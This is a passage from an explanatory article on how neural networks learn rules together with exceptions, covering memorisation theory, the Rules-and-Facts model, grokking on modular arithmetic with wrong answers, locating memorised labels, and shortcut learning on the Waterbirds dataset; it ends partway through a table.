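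When enough exceptions share a pattern, a network can treat that pattern as a rule. The Spanish verb "poner" has the irregular stem "pong-" in "pongo" and throughout the present subjunctive, but not in "pones". Other irregular verbs change their stems in the same forms. *Transformers Over-extend What Humans Underlearn* (2025) reports that Transformers extend this pattern more readily than people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with networks that process words letter by letter.

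For some exceptions, the training data contains no corrections. English speakers say "the meeting lasted an hour" but not "an hour was lasted by the meeting", and nobody lists the verbs that sound wrong in the passive. The model tested in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) nevertheless matched people's judgements of such verbs, including how bad each passive sounded. Its preferences were weakly related to how often each verb occurred in the active and the passive. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examined a similar mistake, using "laughed him" to mean "made him laugh". The models' tendency to make such mistakes could rise and fall during training, so testing at a single point may be misleading.

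There is less evidence about how models handle exceptions internally. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) found that, in this early language model, several components were essential for both regular and irregular verbs, while others mattered mainly for irregular and complex cases. This is compatible with training adding components for exceptions to a shared set, but it does not show that the added components cancel a rule. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested fully trained models on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, the model kept to the default rule when an exception applied, and in 1.3% it invoked an exception without grounds. The imbalance resembles over-regularisation, though the test does not show how it arose in training.

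### Regular examples keep the rule in place

With irregular verbs, most of the data support the rule. The regular verbs serve as contrast data, so a weight specific to "go" has to cancel the rule for that verb, as in the linear model. The next case is a solvable theory of rules and random facts, which gives the number of exceptions a network can memorise before it applies the rule less accurately. In networks trained on modular arithmetic with some wrong answers, researchers can look for where the exceptions are stored.

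Even when Hupkes and colleagues made a pair of instructions break the rule every time it appeared, the network still saw examples of the rule, because the same instructions kept their usual meanings in almost every other sentence. A network that had learned English and was then trained only on irregular verbs would see no such examples, so nothing in its new data would reinforce the "-ed" rule.

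## A solvable theory of learning a rule and random facts together

Storing "went" costs a network little. Storing thousands of unrelated exceptions might distort the rule, or might be impossible.

Large networks can store many exceptions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but only 9.8% on new ones, which is about chance. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Weight decay stopped one older network from fitting random labels, but not the others.

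When trained on the true labels, the CIFAR-10 network classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. It could have memorised every training label, so limited capacity cannot explain why it learned general patterns.

### Why rare examples are worth storing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that storing individual labels can improve accuracy on new data. Feldman measures the memorisation of an example as a difference between two probabilities:

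memorisation = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

The second term is essentially the consistency score of Jiang and colleagues, so the examples they rank as irregular are the ones a network has to memorise.

The argument treats each class as a mixture of many small groups, such as one species of bird photographed from below. In a dataset of n examples, many groups appear exactly once. Storing the label of such an example helps if its group makes up about 1/n of all data, because the group will probably turn up again, but has almost no benefit if the group is far rarer. A single example isn't enough to tell which kind of group it came from, so the best strategy is to store all of these labels.

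Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third most common is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are each the only one from their group. The lowest possible error in this setting is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

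The argument does not cover a wrong label in a well-represented group, where the other examples already give the right answer and memorising the wrong label can do harm. An irregular form such as "went", by contrast, is correct and common enough to be worth memorising for its own sake.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these pictures lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. That gap is small, but Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test pictures, 2.6% of the test set, that each depended heavily on a single memorised training picture. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*,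 argue that memorised examples can also help with new combinations of rare features.

Memorisation does not always help, however. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each picture an extra random label and penalised the network when a separate output layer could predict that label from its features. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100.

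### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, treat recall of the exceptions as a goal in itself. Their model generates data in three steps:

1. Draw n inputs, each consisting of d random numbers from a bell curve.
2. Choose a hidden "teacher" with one weight for each of the d numbers. Label an input +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.
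3. With probability ε, replace an example's label with the result of a coin flip.

The coin-flip labels are the facts. The learner sees the inputs and labels, but not which labels are facts. It gets two scores: its error on new inputs labelled by the teacher, and the share of training facts it gets wrong.

Half of the coin flips agree with the teacher by luck, so only a fraction ε/2 of the labels contradict the rule. In the paper's main example, ε is 0.1, so 5% of the labels contradict it. To the learner, these data are the same as data with occasional labelling errors. Only the scoring differs, because it rewards the learner for reproducing the labels that contradict the rule.

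The theory describes the limit in which n and d are both very large and their ratio is fixed. The main example has about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, of which 2 follow the rule. An ideal learner that knows ε and how the teacher was drawn, but not the teacher's weights, would have an error of 0.2008 on new inputs, the lowest any method could achieve. This error is high because the data are scarce.

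### Why a linear model has to compromise

A linear model has one weight for each input dimension, like the teacher. If its weights matched the teacher's, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels are coin flips, independent of the teacher's answers. To recall more facts, it has to move its weights away from the teacher's, which also changes its answers on new inputs.

With the squared loss, a linear model can fit every label only if there are no more examples than dimensions. With the hinge loss, it can fit more, because the loss ignores an example once the model classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin. By the paper's formula, the limit is about 3.8 examples per dimension when ε is 0.1. The linear model can therefore recall every fact in the main example, but only by applying the rule less well. Farné and colleagues found no level of regularisation (here, a penalty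 on large weights) at which errors on the facts and on the rule were both low.

### Separate capacity for the rule and the facts

An overparameterised model can avoid most of this conflict. The researchers pass the input through a fixed layer of random units and train only the output weights. As the number of units grows, the model approaches kernel regression, which bases its answers on the similarity between inputs. The kernel K(ρ) gives that similarity as a function of the overlap ρ, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different random inputs. Only two properties of the kernel affect the errors:

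μ1² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, μ1, measures how quickly similarity increases with overlap between different inputs. It lets training examples affect the answers to new inputs, so it governs how the model learns the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the extra similarity an input has only with itself. It lets the model correct its answer to one training example with almost no effect on others, much like the item-specific weights in the hand-worked model.

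The part of the model that stores facts also helps it learn the rule. With the squared loss and a penalty of strength λ, the model treats new inputs exactly as a linear model with a penalty of (λ + μ⋆²)/μ1² would. Storage capacity therefore acts as regularisation, and rule learning is best when

(λ + μ⋆²)/μ1² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

For ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.94. If the kernel's ratio μ⋆²/μ1² is also 0.94, the model can recall every fact and learn the rule as well as any of these models can, without a further penalty λ. If the ratio is lower, learning the rule best requires a positive λ, which makes the model forget some facts. If the ratio is higher, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

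The figures below come from solving the paper's equations for the main example. ReLU and erf are two common choices for the random units, and "no penalty" means λ is vanishingly small.

| Model, squared loss | μ⋆²/μ1² | No penalty: rule error | No penalty: facts wrong | Best penalty for the rule: rule error | Best penalty for the rule: facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.229 | 20% | 0.208 | 24% |
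| erf kernel | 0.09 | 0.221 | 0% | 0.208 | 17% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 0.212 | 0% | 0.208 | 1.3% |
| Kernel with the ideal ratio | 0.94 | 0.208 | 0% | 0.208 | 0% |

All four models reach the same lowest error on the rule, 0.2084, but they differ greatly in how many facts they fail to recall at that error. With the hinge loss, the lowest errors are 0.2094 for the linear model, 0.2068 for erf and 0.2031 for ReLU. ReLU's error is very close to the ideal 0.2008, but no kernel with the hinge loss recalls every fact at its lowest rule error.

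Weight decay erased the old regularity in the shop model, but here most examples follow the rule, so moderate weight decay removes memorised facts while improving how well the model learns the rule.

More data helps the models less than it helps the ideal learner. With 100 times as much data, the ideal learner's error falls about 100-fold, but that of kernel regression with the squared loss falls only tenfold. Numerical results suggest the same slower rate for the hinge loss. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

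### Cats, dogs and cars

The theory assumes fixed features, so the researchers also trained ordinary image networks on a version of the task built from CIFAR-10. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each car a random label. Of the 6,144 training pictures, 1,228 were cars. After training each network without weight decay, the researchers froze its features and refitted only the output layer with different penalties.

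With random, untrained features, the output layer that was best at telling new cats from dogs got many of the cars' assigned labels wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both scores but did not remove the trade-off between them. With a four-layer network, the best output layer for cats and dogs still gave every car its assigned label. The two trained networks had about the same number of weights but differed in more than depth, so depth may not be the reason.

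The picture task is easier than the theoretical one in one important way. In the theory, facts and rule examples are the same kind of input, and half of the facts contradict the rule. In the picture task, the facts are randomly labelled cars, which a network can tell apart from cats and dogs, and their labels don't contradict the rule for cats and dogs. The experiment shows that trained features can support a rule and a set of stored answers, but randomly mislabelling some cats and dogs would more closely test whether they can support a rule and its exceptions.

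How long training lasts may matter too. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found that large two-layer networks learn useful features first and overfit much later. If training continues for very long, "feature unlearning" can also occur, in which the error on new data rises again.

### One exception in a ranking

Coin flips are unrelated to one another, so no single fact changes the rule much. An exception to an ordering can have wider effects. In *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), a model learns that A beats B, B beats C, and so on up to F beats G. It should infer that B beats E without having seen that pair. The training data also include one exception, E beats C, which creates a loop in which C beats D, D beats E, and E beats C.

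The model again has a fixed random layer and trained output weights. Its behaviour depends on the layer's conjunctivity, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the layer represents the two items in a pair separately, so the model can only give each item a rank and compare the ranks. No set of ranks can reproduce a loop. At 1, every pair has its own representation, so the model can store any answer but does not generalise to new pairs. A typical layer of ReLU units has a conjunctivity of about 0.15.

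Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, solved the model exactly for values in between. Without regularisation, it reproduces every training answer, including the exception. For a new pair, its output is the first item's rank minus the second's. The stored answer for E and C therefore has no direct effect on any other pair, but learning it changes the ranks. Gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest weights, which splits the work between a pair-specific correction and a shift in the ranks of E and C. That shift spreads to their neighbours. At a conjunctivity of 0.2, the formula gives these ranks:

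| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exception | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.47 | −0.98 |
| Change caused by the exception | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Result | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.28 | −0.85 |

The exception adds a second ranking in the opposite direction. B still beats E, but by about 0.1 instead of 0.65. In the 2025 simulations, the model generalised correctly only when conjunctivity was below about 0.3. By the exact formula, the comparisons of B with E and C with F fail first, at a conjunctivity of about 0.28.

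The 2026 paper uses longer lists and tests only pairs with both items outside the loop, so its thresholds are not directly comparable. With nine items and the exception F beats D, the formula predicts that the model will wrongly rank G above C once conjunctivity exceeds 0.33. Adding one item at each end of the list lowers that threshold to 0.17, while adding two items to the loop lowers it only to 0.31. An exception can therefore cause errors at lower conjunctivity when there are more items outside the loop.

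Another difference is that regularisation here discourages the pair-specific correction and can make the model rank items on opposite sides of the loop the wrong way round. In the Rules-and-Facts model, a moderate penalty improves the rule by averaging out unrelated errors, which is impossible with a single exception.

Cheng and Lippl checked these predictions by fine-tuning four small language models on invented results of matches between sports teams and on comparisons of poker hands. The models usually generalised correctly to new pairs on the same side of the loop. For pairs on opposite sides, some models did well and others did worse than chance.

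### When the exceptions follow a pattern

Coin flips can contradict the rule in at most half of the examples. At ε = 1, every label is random and there is no rule to learn. Suppose instead that a share f of the labels is reversed. With two classes, reversing 95% of the teacher's labels produces the same data as reversing 5% of the labels from a teacher with the opposite weights. In the main example, the squared-loss models would learn the opposite rule with an error of 0.208 and disagree with the original teacher on 79% of new inputs. At f = 1, every label follows the opposite rule, so there are no exceptions.

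With two classes, an ideal model's decisions change only once more than half of the labels in each class are reversed. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that with 49% reversed, an ideal model of the noisy data still makes the same decisions as a model of the clean data. Learning that model takes much more data, because the correct label is only slightly more common than the wrong one.

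With more classes, random errors can outnumber correct labels without hiding the rule. *Who Said What* (2017) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits with 80% of the labels wrong misclassified 8.23% of new digits. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, so each wrong label appeared about 9% of the time and the right one 20%. If 80% of the 3s had instead been labelled 8, a network would learn to call them 8s. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten noisy labels for every clean one reached 85% accuracy.

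Neither theory begins with a model that already follows a rule, but a short calculation shows what could happen to one. Suppose a linear model starts with the teacher's weights, and new training examples require the negative of the teacher's output. Gradient descent finds the nearest weights that fit these examples, which reverses the weights in the directions that the training inputs cover and leaves the others alone. With one training example for every ten input dimensions, the model still agrees with the old rule on about 80% of unseen inputs. With one for every two dimensions, it agrees on half, and with as many examples as dimensions, it agrees on none. The inputs share no constant feature, such as the shopkeeper, that could trigger an override, so enough varied examples replace the old rule completely.

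Cheng and Lippl ran a related experiment with the poker hands, without an exception in the ranking. In one version, every training answer reversed the true odds. Most of the fine-tuned models still did better than chance on new pairs of hands, so they had learned the reversed order as a rule. All but one of the fine-tuning set-ups did worse on the reversed order than on the true one, which suggests that earlier knowledge interfered, though that knowledge was slight. Because the tests used the same kind of question as the training, they cannot show whether the models would still have given the true odds in another context.

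## Modular arithmetic with some wrong answers

In the Rules-and-Facts model, a large network has room to store exceptions without disturbing the rule. Modular addition is a good test of whether trained networks store the rule and the exceptions separately, because researchers know what the weights look like once a network has learned the rule.

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With the numbers 0 to 96 on the dial, 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. Researchers usually choose a prime number such as 97, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible addition problems. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 61 comes after 60. It trains on some of the problems and is tested on the rest. Guessing gives the right answer about 1% of the time.

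### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network trained on a small dataset of this kind can fit all its training examples while still at chance accuracy on new ones, then reach perfect accuracy on those too after much more training. Smaller datasets required more training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay in generalising with images, language and molecules, and found a way to remove it from arithmetic.

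After the jump, the weights of a two-layer network form waves. Each hidden neuron has a frequency f, and its weights rise and fall f times as the input number goes from 0 to 96. The neuron adds the wave values for the two numbers, m and n, and squares the total. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, and their product contains a wave that depends only on m + n. The neuron's weights to the 97 possible answers form a wave of the same frequency. Apart from some leftover terms, its contribution to answer q is therefore proportional to

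cos(2π·f·(m + n − q)/97)

For the right answer, m + n − q is either 0 or 97, so every neuron contributes its maximum. For any other answer, neurons with different frequencies contribute positive and negative amounts that nearly cancel. In a wide network, the leftover terms also nearly cancel.

### Neurons for the rule and neurons for the errors

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 sums, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random numbers. In this main run, without weight decay, the network learned nearly all the training answers, including about 1,650 random ones, and still got nearly all the new sums right. They also varied the share of replaced answers from 0 to 90% and the share of sums used for training from 10 to 90%.

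To find out which neurons did what, the researchers measured how closely each neuron's weights resembled a single wave. Any set of weights can be broken down into wave components. If s1, s2 and so on are the components' shares of the total strength, then

score = s1² + s2² + ...

The score is 1 for a neuron with all its strength in one component and 0.1 for a neuron with its strength spread evenly over ten components. In the trained network, the scores formed two clusters.

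The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still got the new sums and the correctly labelled training sums right. Its accuracy on the whole training set levelled off at about 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, accuracy on new sums fell while recall of the wrong answers stayed high.

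The two groups are not fully independent. The low-scoring neurons also help to cancel the leftover terms in the rule's calculation, so removing them affects how clearly the right answer stands out on new sums, even when it still ranks first. The rule also keeps working on the sums with wrong answers, but the memorising neurons override it. For these sums, Doshi and colleagues found two peaks among the network's 97 outputs, a higher one at the memorised answer and a lower one at the true answer.

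### How weight decay removes the errors

Weight decay made the network give the true answers to sums it had only ever seen with wrong ones.

| Weight decay constant | New sums | Training sums with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all correct | gives the wrong answers it was trained on |
| 5 | nearly all correct | gives some of the wrong answers and corrects the rest |
| 15 | nearly all correct | gives the true answers |
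| 20 | correct at first, later at chance | at chance by the end |

With strong enough decay, the network first fitted all the training examples and learned the rule. It then stopped reproducing the wrong answers, and its training accuracy fell from about 100% to about 65%. Almost all the low-scoring neurons had become wave-like. As in the Rules-and-Facts model, decay removed the exceptions and left the rule, which 65% of the training answers still depended on.

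These decay settings are extreme. At the learning rate of 0.01 used here, a decay constant of 15 shrinks every weight by 15% per step, compared with 0.01% at typical language-model pre-training settings. The result therefore does not imply that ordinary weight decay will remove wrong answers from a language model.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect in the two-layer network. The rule needs only 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 neurons can have about ten for each and still apply the rule when some are switched off. Doshi and colleagues argue that memorised answers lack this redundancy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs during training, instead left the memorising neurons in place and reduced their output. A network that gives the true answers may therefore still contain the neurons that memorised the wrong ones.

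The effects of dropout and batch normalisation did not carry over well to other network designs. In a small Transformer and a three-layer network, only weight decay made them discard all the wrong answers. Dropout mostly prevented these networks from learning the training data properly, and with batch normalisation they kept both the rule and the errors.

### When a rule is cheaper than a list

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why weight decay favours the rule. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into outputs. The usual loss for classifiers rewards confident correct answers, which require larger weights, while weight decay penalises large weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Memorising another example requires larger weights, but a rule that already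 covers the example does not need them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule needs 3,000 units of weight and each memorised answer needs 2. Memorising 1,000 training examples then takes 2,000 units, which is less than the rule needs. Memorising 4,000 takes 8,000 units, which is more. The two methods need equal weight at 1,500 examples.

We can extend the same numbers to data with errors if we assume that storing a wrong answer takes the same resources whether or not the network also has the rule.

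| Training examples | Memorise everything | Rule, if all answers are correct | Rule plus memorised errors, if 35% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 5,800 |

With 35% wrong answers, learning the rule and memorising the errors takes less weight than memorising everything once there are more than about 2,300 examples. With 80% wrong, the threshold is 7,500. Whatever the share of errors, the threshold is 1,500 correct examples, because the errors take the same weight to memorise whether or not the network learns the rule. The network could also learn the rule without memorising the errors. With 4,000 examples, this saves 2,800 units of weight, and strong weight decay can make that saving outweigh the lost training accuracy. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments, networks with more training data tolerated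 a larger share of errors, which fits this account.

For grokking to be delayed, the rule must be slower to learn than memorisation as well as more efficient, so that the network memorises first and switches later. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with one circuit that memorises and one that implements the rule. The delay appeared when both conditions held and disappeared when they removed either one.

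They then tested the theory on small Transformers, using 113 numbers instead of 97. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach a given confidence as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The size of the weights needed varied considerably with their random starting values, so the tipping point differs between runs.

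The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all the sums until it was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay barely affected this threshold. Every example in the subset followed the rule, so a network can lose a rule that no training example contradicts, because the remaining data are easier to memorise.

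Near the tipping point, the two circuits can also coexist. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with a clear partial jump, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay. Grokking can happen without weight decay, and Doshi and colleagues' network learned the rule with none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. They also expect larger models to contain many circuits that vary in efficiency and learning speed, which would make sharp jumps less likely.

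### The rule under 80% wrong answers

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons on data with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At 80%, the networks gave many wrong answers to new sums. When the researchers deleted all but the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect, which suggests that the networks had learned the rule. The deleted frequencies contained most of what the networks needed to reproduce the wrong answers.

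Removing whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done, helped much less. Individual neurons contained both a wave that served the rule and other components that served the errors. Doshi and colleagues' network already answered new sums correctly before they removed anything, so their experiment was not a strong test of whether removing neurons can recover a hidden rule. The networks also differed in activation function, loss and the share of wrong answers.

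A similar filter worked less well on a Transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer reduced its recall of the wrong answers from 100% to 36.8% and raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. Filtering this way also requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves, and nobody has an equivalent description for most of what a language model learns.

Liu and Lu also report that networks learn wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, the reverse of the order that Jiang and colleagues found for images. Their curves for modular addition are better evidence for this than their test on handwritten digits, whose result does not require any memorisation. After one pass through digit data with 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that misreads 97% of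 the digits will match a random wrong label about one time in nine, or 10.8%, by chance.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, traced how the rule and the exceptions compete across the layers of a small Transformer. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 ordinary sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The model learned the rule first, and by step 4,000 it gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

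Even then, the model computed the true answers. The researchers applied its output step to its intermediate layers to see which first digit each layer favoured. On the sums with wrong answers, layer 2 favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. Layer 3 favoured the true digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100%.

The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 as 6108, although the true sum is 7564. The most important neuron for this error had an activation of 2.07 on that sum before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern across other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations made the model lose many of its memorised answers, but it still added new numbers correctly. The exceptions were therefore small changes to neurons that the model also used for addition, and there was no separate set of neurons to remove.

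A second task showed that memorised answers can depend on the rule's intermediate steps. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which require first identifying the mentor. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the model's activations, the model became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised, even though it could have memorised them without identifying the mentor. The effect on correct reasoning was larger.

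### Storage in overlapping directions

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This is called superposition. The combinations overlap, but this causes little interference if the features rarely occur together. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether memorised examples can share neurons in the same way.

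Their model compressed lists of 10,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero, into two numbers and tried to reconstruct the lists. With a small dataset, the model gave each training example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and the examples formed a regular polygon. With a large dataset, it represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. At sizes in between, the arrangement was messy, and reconstruction of new lists got worse before it got better as the dataset grew.

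Adam Jermyn replicated the main results, although the changes happened at different dataset sizes. Jermyn also found that the model switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times, and that the strength of weight decay did not affect when this happened. In another run, one example appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000. The model gave it its own direction alongside four general features, and the fifth feature disappeared. The memorised example had displaced a general feature, which would be less likely in a network with more than two dimensions.

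The model is tiny, and its examples do not contradict any rule, but it shows why searching for "the neuron that stores this example" can fail. Both neurons help store every example, so removing either would damage them all.

### Searching image networks for memorised labels

Earlier work had suggested that image networks memorise odd examples in their last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this by giving 10% of training pictures wrong labels. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

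Tests on individual neurons suggested something different. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers switched off the most important neurons for a picture until the network changed its answer. (In most layers, a "neuron" means a whole channel of the image filter.) They had to switch off 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical neurons were scattered across layers, and those for mislabelled pictures mattered less to the rest of the training set.

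Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons hold each memorised label. But the network might still recognise the object and score the memorised label only slightly above the true one. A small disturbance anywhere could then change the answer, so the neuron count can't show whether the label is stored in a few neurons or is just easily overturned.

The researchers also showed that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons. They kept some neurons always active and assigned a few of the others to each example, switching these on only when that example came up. Removing the assigned neurons after training on CIFAR-10 cut recall of the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new pictures from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also reduced accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the affected pictures were ambiguous or unusual. Networks trained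 with ordinary dropout did not separate memorisation in this way.

Studies of language models have not settled on a location either. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of memorisation in machine learning, concluded that memorisation can be localised but found no consensus on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) planted wrong labels in 12 language tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found small groups of neurons in early layers that give a language model access to what it knows about a particular entity, such as a person. This is evidence that the knowledge is stored locally, or at least accessed locally, but the study did not find such neurons for every entity.

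### Separating memories by curvature

Memories that share neurons with general abilities may still use different directions in the space of weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) looked for these directions by measuring how sharply the loss curves along them. A direction that matters for one memorised example may have high curvature for that example and almost none for the others. If its curvature is 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example averages 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memories while preserving general abilities.

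The researchers tested this on an image Transformer with 86 million weights, trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Editing two of its layers had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the random label it was trained on | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for the same pictures | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The edit involved no retraining, so the ability to recognise most of these pictures must already have been in the network. As in the arithmetic experiments, the memorised labels had hidden the general pattern without destroying it.

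In the language model OLMo-2 7B, editing three layers reduced exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact recitation of famous quotations that the researchers had not used to choose the edit fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its performance was 95 to 106% of the original on logical reasoning tests, but 74 to 86% on factual questions answered from memory and 66 to 74% on mathematics.

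The edit damaged the model's arithmetic. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned correctly as far as 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Low average curvature identifies weights with narrow uses, which can include weights that implement a rule.

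They think memorisation is probably highly distributed, even though the difference between memories and general abilities is clearer in some layers. They also warn that the memories could resurface with further training. A follow-up, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), analyses the idea in a linear model whose inputs include a "barcode", which carries no generally useful information about the data but which the model can use to fit errors in particular training labels. The paper notes that this kind of editing cannot delete a single chosen piece of information.

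### If all the wrong answers followed a pattern

The wrong answers in the arithmetic experiments were random, but wrong answers can also follow a rule, as the reversed labels did. Suppose every answer were one too high, so that 60 + 50 = 14 instead of 13. This rule is no harder to represent than the original. A two-layer network already trained to add could learn it by shifting each neuron's output weights by one answer, with the last answer wrapping around to 0. The waves that combine the two numbers could stay the same. The network's answer to every sum would change, even though most of the mechanism that produced the old answers remained.

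## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

The arithmetic experiments used random wrong answers, but in many real datasets the examples that break one rule follow another. Most photographs of cows show grass, and a network trained on them may learn to identify cows by the grass. A cow on a beach breaks that rule, but a network that recognised the animal itself would need no exception for it.

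Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut, which works on test data that resemble the training data but fails under other conditions. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Both position and shape predicted the right label in every training picture, so nothing in the data favoured shape.

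### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying shortcuts. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto forests, lakes or oceans, and the task is to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Some of the images break the shortcut of judging the bird by its background.

| Training photographs | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
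| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs. The rule is that water in the background means a waterbird, and 240 photographs contradict it. A network can fit these photographs by learning to recognise the birds, or by keeping the background rule and memorising the exceptions.

Researchers measure the difference with the worst-group error, the highest error rate among the four groups. A network that used only the background would be wrong on 5% of photographs like those in the training set, but its worst-group error would be 100%.

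### Larger models did worse on the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pretrained network and then through a layer of 1 to 10,000 random units, and trained only the output weights. They also trained whole networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Few of the blond people in CelebA are men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut.

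To counter the imbalance, the researchers gave each group the same total weight in the loss, so each photo of a waterbird on land counted about 62 times as much as each photo of a landbird on land.

| Model | Worst-group error, training photographs | Worst-group error, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
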